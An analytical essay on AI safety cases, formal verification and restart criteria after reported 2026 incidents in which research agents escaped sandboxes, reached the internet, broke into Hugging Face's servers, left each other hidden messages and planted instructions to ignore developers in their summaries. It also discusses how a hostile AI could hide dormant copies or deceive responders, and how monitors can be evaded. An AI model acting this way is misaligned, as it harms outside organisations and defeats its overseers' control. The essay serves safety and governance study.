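The paper's main complaint is that much of the AI literature treats safety cases as a way to decide whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The paper gives the example of aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and not just because the test aircraft didn't crash. For AI, the corresponding decisions include what to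 leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

The York researchers also question the threshold of harm that AI researchers use. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines by billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Goal misspecification is a recognised hazard at any scale, so it is unclear whether a safety case that uses this threshold should ignore the smaller harms from misspecification, and who should decide.

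They propose a standard cycle for managing risk. Developers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and document what remains. A named "risk owner" then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more safeguards. In Britain, the owner has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP for extinction risks, where the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability would otherwise rule out any deployment.

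ALARP would make developers answer useful questions. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Under ALARP, the company would have to explain why a second, independent monitor at a similar cost was not worth adding. But ALARP is a poor substitute for a limit on risk, because without a limit a developer could accept a large risk on the grounds that reducing it was very expensive. British regulators normally apply ALARP only below a ceiling, which for members of the public is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

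The paper's example shows how hard the remaining risk is to measure. It cites OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions, and says the developer might accept the risk that remained. But the models' awareness of being tested probably explained part of the improvement, so the risk in real use could be higher than the figure the owner accepts. The top claim in the paper's diagram is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe, but the diagram works through only two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is enough to illustrate the notation, but a real case would need an argument that the list of dangers was complete.

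Other researchers object to safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues at York discuss the objection that writing one has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who read the British military standard as requiring just one compelling case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout a system's life, and that treating it as a form to complete is a known failure that engineers call "paper safety". This is a fair defence of the method when it is done well, but it doesn't show that companies competing to release models would use it that way.

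OpenAI's guidelines address part of the critique, because they apply during training and allow a safety case to be withdrawn when something changes. But they start at reinforcement learning, so documentation begins after the earlier decisions about data and design that the York researchers emphasise.

Long (2026), a PhD student among York's safety engineers, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that their methods run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to advanced AI. An engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, the safety case misses risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things beyond their control. The engineer also specifies the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually considers only its intended use.

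Both steps are difficult for a general-purpose agent. If it writes a program that later runs on a customer's server, that program could be inside or outside the boundary. A list of operating conditions is also of limited use for a product people buy to handle unfamiliar tasks. These difficulties also weaken the comparison with aircraft. Engineers can usually calculate how a design decision affects a wing, but AI developers can't calculate how a change in training will affect everything a model does. The difficulties are less serious for a single training run, where the developer controls the machines and can list them.

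### Guaranteed safe AI

A mathematical proof would be the strictest kind of evidence in a safety case. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose co-authors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can be a limit on a probability:

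P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

For the developer's sandbox, for example, the world model lists every machine, every connection between them and the rules for what may pass along each connection. It allows for the AI sending any data. The specification is that no data from the AI reaches an unlisted machine. The verifier traces every permitted path from the sandbox and checks that none leads outside. The proof covers anything the AI could send, so the verifier doesn't have to predict what the AI will do.

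The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the proof bounds the chance of a violation at ε, and δ is the chance that reality differs from the model in a way that matters, the real chance can be as high as ε + δ. If ε is 1 in a billion and δ is 1 in 100, the developer can claim only that the chance of a violation is at most about 1 in 100. In one case, researchers had proved that a central step of the WPA2 Wi-Fi security protocol was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it without contradicting the proof. Their attack made devices install the same encryption key more than once, and the proof had not modelled key installation.

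Broad claims are even harder to prove. To prove that nobody will come to serious harm, the verifier would need a world model of computers, people and perhaps biology, as well as an exact definition of harm. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can't model the physical world accurately enough for such strong guarantees. Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and suggested that a safety case should ideally argue that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software.

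Supporters reply that advanced AI could do much of the work. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, just as it takes longer to find the factors of 3,599 than to check that 59 × 61 = 3,599. An untrusted AI could therefore propose a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program that people understand could check the proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme led by Dalrymple that aims to build "gatekeepers" of this kind for specific jobs, such as running an electricity grid.

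Researchers have proved properties of trained models, but only small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a list. If the lists are short, a computer can test such a network on every possible one. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give about 17 million lists. Twenty numbers give about 10^36, which is too many to test, so the proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding allowed shorter proofs with stronger guarantees, but nobody understands a whole frontier model nearly that well.

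Ordinary software is more promising for proofs. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which should reduce that effort. People still need to decide whether the specification and world model are right.

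### Why containment is undecidable in general

A well-known result seems to rule out this approach. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their argument uses the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs. The steps are:

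1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and its input and always answers correctly.
2. Take any program T whose halting is in question. Write a new program that simulates T harmlessly and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. The harm checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

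The paper applies this to superintelligent AI because such a system could presumably run any program. It concludes by similar reasoning that no algorithm can always decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

The result is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every program. People can still prove properties of particular programs. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to verify, and the seL4 researchers verified a much more complicated one by designing it with the proof in mind.

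A checker can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't verify. Linux has such a checker for small programs that users want to run inside its core. It originally rejected every program with a loop, because a loop might never end. Since 2019 it has accepted loops when it can establish that they will finish. Checkers like this reject some safe programs. A developer could apply the same rule to an AI that writes its own code by running only the programs that come with a valid proof.

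A time limit also makes a criterion such as "keep the model contained" easier to verify. Whether a program will ever do something is undecidable in general, but whether it will do so within 90 days on a given computer is a finite question, although there may be too many possible inputs to answer it in practice.

A cautious checker would probably reject almost any important claim about a large language model's behaviour, since developers train these models for performance, not ease of proof. For now, proofs are more useful for the software around the model. In the worked safety case, a verified sandbox might cut the chance of escape from 1 in 20 to 1 in 50, with the remaining risk coming from faulty hardware and human mistakes. If the monitor still failed in half of all escapes, the direct route alone would have a 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000, chance of causing serious harm. That would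 use up the whole risk allowance, so the developer would have to improve the monitor or the model's behaviour before training could go ahead.

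## Declaring an incident contained and restarting training

A training run can go wrong even after reviewers have approved its safety case. Someone then has to stop it, and someone has to decide later that the incident is over and work can resume. OpenAI had to decide when to resume several times in 2026, after its agents got out of their test environments. In July it resumed testing soon after a repair, and the agents reached the internet again within days.

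### What "over" means

An incident is fully over when the activity has stopped, staff have found every copy of the system and everything it changed, they have removed the cause, and an authorized person has judged the remaining risk low enough for work to resume.

Stopping the system is the easiest to confirm, but it doesn't undo what the system has already done. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had put instructions to ignore developer messages into 27 of its own summaries of earlier work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A model that later reads such a summary might follow the instructions, even after the process that wrote them has ended. Staff therefore have to search for notes, passwords and accounts as well as copies of the weights.

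A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that no copy of the AI survived only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a copy has survived on some machine, and a search would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy is still there falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If the copy is dormant and the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%.

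Waiting before declaring an incident contained can help. Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the virus's longest incubation period. That rule works because the incubation period is known. Nobody knows a similar limit for an AI system, and one trying to evade its developers could wait longer than any period they announced.

Removing the cause requires closing the route the system used and addressing why the system used it. If a model escaped through a software flaw because its training had rewarded cheating, it may look for another flaw after the first is repaired.

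The last condition is a decision about acceptable risk. Staff may never fully understand what went wrong, but a company can still reasonably resume training under tighter limits if it says how much risk it is accepting. It helps if the person who decides doesn't run the project waiting to restart.

### Delaying a system without ending the threat

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts some of these steps in order. It uses "containment" to mean stopping an incident already under way by cutting the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The system may survive this. Responders have to neutralise the threat before relaxing any restriction, because otherwise they would restore the conditions that existed before containment.

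Containment is especially hard to confirm when the AI system is hostile. The system could leave dormant copies on many devices, deceive the people trying to delete it, or start up again when responders loosen network restrictions. Those restrictions may only delay such a system, so the absence of suspicious activity is weak evidence that responders can safely reopen the network.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control from loss of control to a hostile system. If many AI systems interact in a harmful way that none of them is aiming for, the harm should end when people disconnect them from one another. For this case, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a hostile system, he recommends measures that become more drastic as the incident gets worse, up to shutting down power supplies.

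His framework covers only catastrophic incidents and excludes detection and verification. He argues that a response should still work when both are poor. This is plausible for stopping a system, because responders who are unsure can shut down more than necessary. It is much less plausible for lifting the restrictions, because a mistaken all-clear restores what the system had lost.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers smaller failures inside a company. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what AI systems do to a developer's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This definition also suggests a restart test. Before resuming training, a developer could demonstrate that it can do each of these four things fast enough.

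Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a typical AI company from published safety frameworks and laws, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but they don't identify anyone with the authority to pause or restrict a system. They identify someone who can expand a model's deployment, but no one who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so. Still, if outsiders don't know who can order a halt, they can't know whether that person agreed to end it.

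### The repair that did not last

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running these models found unintended ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages on a shared internal service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how significant it was.

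On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Over the following days, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

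OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs.

The July repair met the first condition for a few days at most. Staff cleared the message board only as a side effect of the rebuilding, without knowing what the agents had used it for. They also left the cause in place. OpenAI later identified four contributing patterns: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

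The incident does not fit neatly into either of Gruetzemacher's categories, even leaving aside that it was far from catastrophic. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test rather than escape human control, but they worked around the repair much as a hostile system would. For a restart, a system's goals probably matter less than whether it keeps looking for ways around its containment. A quick reset is not enough if it does.

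OpenAI could have based a restart test on its own measurements, which showed that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. For example, it could have required that such communication occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs of a retrained model. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs with no severe cases, assuming the monitor missed none.

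### How far the effects spread

Finding every effect took much longer than stopping the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number covers more than one event because it came from a broad review of model activity that began after the July incident.

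According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository. Reuters also reported that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

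In September, the company set deadlines of six business days for publishing a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly when they involve other organisations. Outsiders often most need to know about those cases, because they may have passwords to change or files to check.

### Restart tests compared

A restart can be judged by whether the company published its test beforehand, whether the test was measurable, and who checked the result. The table compares four decisions at OpenAI on these points.

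| Work that resumed | Test public beforehand? | Measurable? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations, early July | No | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Individual research workloads, from late July | Only for work still paused on 18 August | Partly | OpenAI |
| The largest planned training run, 28 August | Yes, in general terms | No | OpenAI |
| Frontier training, 1 October | Yes, in general terms | No | OpenAI, using its own agents as attackers |

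OpenAI promised to respond, if necessary by slowing or stopping development, whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". This rule doesn't define "unacceptable" or give a condition for starting again.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then considered each type of work separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, OpenAI explained these steps and listed new security requirements, including that breaking a single component should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

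This was the best of OpenAI's restart conditions. An attacker can test it by taking control of one component and seeing what else they can reach from there. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until staff moved them to environments that met the new standard, and OpenAI moved safety research first. But some other work had already resumed before the requirements were public.

The condition for the largest planned run was much weaker. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not say how many tests it would require or the highest rate of misbehaviour it would accept, so readers could not have predicted how long the hold would last. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the run started on 28 August, ten days later.

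### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The incident tested OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the first outside answer arrived at 9:50, the monitoring system sent its highest alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged the alert at 10:05, but nobody shut down the run until 12:34. Detection took 12 minutes, which was good. But staff had half an hour to act after the alert, so the run should have stopped by 10:32, about two hours earlier than it did.

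According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Judged by the four abilities in Carlucci and colleagues' definition, OpenAI could audit what the model was doing, but it had failed to constrain the model and was slow to halt it. It also could not fully reverse the event, because it could not take back questions that an outside service had already received.

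OpenAI then paused much of the training, testing and other tool use of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). The condition was public, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had been met.

### The October restart

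Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had moved training and evaluation to offline environments and used teams of its own AI agents to attack them.

In some of these test attacks, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and concluded that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

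Under that conclusion, there could still be escape routes that take real effort, and easy ones that the monitors would notice. Relying on monitors is reasonable only if staff can also stop the model quickly, which they had failed to do in September.

The attacks also don't show how many flaws remain, but OpenAI could estimate this by using two teams that don't share results. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If both teams used the same model, though, they would tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate would be too low.

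A published test for restarting training could combine this estimate with a required period of attacks without an escape. For example, OpenAI could resume training once its agents had spent 10,000 hours attacking the repaired system without escaping, and restart the count after every escape.

The 22-day delay before the announcement had some justification. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many companies use, and publishing details too early could have helped attackers. But OpenAI could have announced the restart without describing any flaw. Outsiders had no chance to question the decision before training resumed. The restart came only three days after OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines.

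### Checking that repairs work

Brotli also shows why a repair needs checking. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version, so anyone using the latest release still had the flaw. When a company says it has fixed something, it may mean that someone has written the correction, that staff have installed it everywhere, or that an attacker has tried again and failed.

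On 22 October 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review at OpenAI earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

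The vulnerabilities the reviewers found were separate from the flaws that OpenAI's own agents found before the October restart, so the lack of verification doesn't show that the restart was unsafe. But when the review came out, the public had only OpenAI's word for the repairs. That assurance covered only production safeguards, so it may not apply to every vulnerability the reviewers found. Apollo Research has been assessing four claims inside OpenAI since November, but none of them is about whether these repairs work.

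In an earlier outside investigation, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI to understand why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives valuable evidence about the cause, and OpenAI could not simply dictate its conclusions. But it mostly covers 7 to 13 July, after the failed repair of 5 July, and it was meant to explain the attack rather than test whether it could happen again.

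OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used what it learned to improve its monitors, so the replay may have tested them on a case they were designed to catch. The September alert is better evidence that the monitors can detect an incident, because nobody knew about that one in advance.

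### A faster way to stop

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central stop system. Every research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. If a researcher or a monitor cancels the permission, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. If the central system fails, it blocks requests.

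This solves part of the September problem, since the system can now stop a job that doesn't respond to commands. But the 35 seconds start when the system receives the order to stop. If the monitor had sent that order with its alert on 20 September, the model would have had outside access for about 13 minutes instead of 164. If staff had taken the full half hour to decide, it would have had access for about 43 minutes.

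CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results or disclosed how often it has used the system and how many stops were false alarms. Outsiders could check the 35-second limit fairly easily if the company let them start test jobs and cancel them without warning. Control Room also affects restarts, because OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. According to Infobae, the limit covers only internal research, and OpenAI says it can already withdraw its public models quickly.

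### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September was different because the company was withholding a finished model, not closing an incident. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is more useful than OpenAI's remark that the model missed "the bar", because a benchmark can measure how often a model exceeds its scope. OpenAI would still have to say what rate it would accept.

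If the developer later tries to release the model, repeated testing would also raise the chance that an unsafe version passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests seven successive versions without making any of them safer. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The developer could reduce this risk by setting a limit on attempts in advance, or by reserving a set of tests to use only once. The same problem arises when a developer keeps checking whether a paused training run can resume.

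Anthropic also said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its February policy had dropped the earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, so these pauses are some evidence that a company may stop work without such a pledge. But the length of a pause is not a restart test, because the original problem could remain however long the pause lasts, as it did after OpenAI's July repair.

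### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's scheme, published on 18 November, sets a clearer limit for models still in training. They work in environments without a connection to the live internet, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached it, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The confusion in September arose because staff had to work out what the model was trying to do before they stopped it. Under this scheme they don't have to, because any contact with the internet is a violation.

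The test no longer works once a model moves to the next stage, internal use. Employees can then give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring at this stage. Meeting the research standard does not show that a model will use these connections properly, so moving it to internal use requires a separate decision based on new evidence.

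Automatic stops are also harder to use there. If the models made a million permitted connections a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 50 staff hours a day. If each alarm stopped a job automatically, someone would also have to approve 100 restarts a day. People who approve that many are likely to stop checking them closely, even when an alarm is real.

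## Ceilings on AI capability

Under a capability ceiling, developers would agree not to build AI beyond a certain level of capability until they had met a condition, such as being able to monitor the systems they already have. This would limit how capable the next model may be, whereas OpenAI's rule against internet access during research limits what a model can reach. Like the thresholds in company frameworks, a ceiling is useful only if people can measure the level and the level is a reasonable guide to danger.

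### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. At the first threshold, they would judge safeguards mainly by monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

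The first principle would apply even if alignment succeeded. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would let the limits rise as people's own abilities and their confidence in safety techniques grow. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he expected monitorability and alignment to hold back progress first, and that society would soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

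Altman called this a "high-level idea", and it is not yet a usable success criterion. OpenAI gives no value for the first limit and no pass mark for monitorability. The Greek site Infocom points out that OpenAI also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. OpenAI does not seem to oppose legal enforcement in general. In September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), used *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to ask Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capability. But the company has not said whether those rules should include its ceiling.

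To fill in the missing parts with invented figures, a rule might bar a developer from training a model below a log-perplexity of 0.70 on a sealed test set until outside testers have shown that its monitors miss at most 1% of staged sabotage. By the rule of three, the testers would need about 300 staged attempts with none missed.

Even this version has a gap, because the testers would study models below the ceiling, while a pass would allow models above it. A monitor that works at 0.72 may fail at 0.68. Developers could reduce this problem by raising the ceiling in small steps and repeating the tests after each one, so OpenAI's idea of successive thresholds seems better than a single large jump.

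### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

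Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. Their product is 1/4,096, the same as four factors of 1/8. The perplexity is therefore 8, so the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity is ln 8, or about 2.08. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

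OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He published scores for the company's models on its internal code. The table adds the perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
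|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

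In pretraining, the first and largest stage of development, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Pachocki argues that later stages mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, perplexity tracks the source of new abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for. Perplexity has also stayed informative for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Testing GPT-2 on most of today's benchmarks would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely mastered those of GPT-2's time.

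Pachocki is particularly worried about AI systems improving pretraining itself. When OpenAI began giving open mathematical problems to a model at about 0.76, the model solved one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

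Perplexity also suits a ceiling because developers can estimate it before they reach it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score on the company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A developer could therefore know before starting a run that it would probably cross the limit, and could stop the run if the score fell faster than expected.

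Nobody can predict which abilities a given score will bring. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities in the table would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A ceiling at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against abilities that nobody has seen yet, set without evidence of whether 0.71 is safe.

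### What a perplexity ceiling would miss

A model can do far more when it works through a problem step by step before answering, but its perplexity stays the same. Pachocki lists this among the measure's limits. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. An agreement in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

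Scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −800. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,100, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.73. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is larger than the one between a model that scores 0.80 and the model that started solving open problems.

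Microsoft has shown that two companies can get around this. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft uses the same software as OpenAI to divide text into tokens, and OpenAI let it use the same test set. For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the file in bytes instead of tokens. The two models in the example would then get the same score.

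That would still not let outsiders check the figures, because OpenAI's test set is its own private code, as TechCrunch noted in a report relayed by Infocom. If OpenAI published the code, other developers could train on it, and the scores would mean little. An independent body would probably have to keep a secret test set and run each company's models on it.

Developers now want the score to be as low as possible. Under a binding ceiling, they would want a powerful model whose score stayed just above the limit. This would be an unusual case of Goodhart's law, because they would have a reason to make the model look less capable than it is. For example, a company could leave much of its code out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, or end pretraining at 0.701 and spend the rest of its computing budget on reinforcement learning.

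The size of each step is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the error that any model could remove. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only a fifth. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal reductions in the score could become steadily more dangerous.

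Perplexity is also nearly useless for applying OpenAI's first principle, which concerns how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook humans years ago, when it was still far less capable than they were at nearly everything else. Perplexity can rank models from weaker to stronger for the second principle, but the first needs a different unit, which OpenAI has not proposed.

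### Amodei's speed limits

A few hours before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for legislation. They develop an argument he made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he asked companies to accept embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access who could check whether a company follows its own safety practices. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

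Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Researchers can learn much more about misalignment from current models. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This suggests roughly how long a slowdown should last, but not what researchers must achieve before it ends.

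*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a law covering the most advanced developers. Companies would have to submit to outside tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The other two principles, a waiting period and capability thresholds, limit progress more directly.

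| Restraint | What people would measure | Who would decide | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ceiling | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards, at first mainly monitorability |
| Amodei's September slowdown | The rate of progress | Companies, with government support | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Days since a much more capable model was ready | The law; an agency could extend the period | 60 to 90 days pass |
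| Amodei's capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities | A qualified agency | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| Anthropic's own training delay | No published measure | Anthropic | Satisfactory progress by January 2027 |

During the waiting period, a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve later frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

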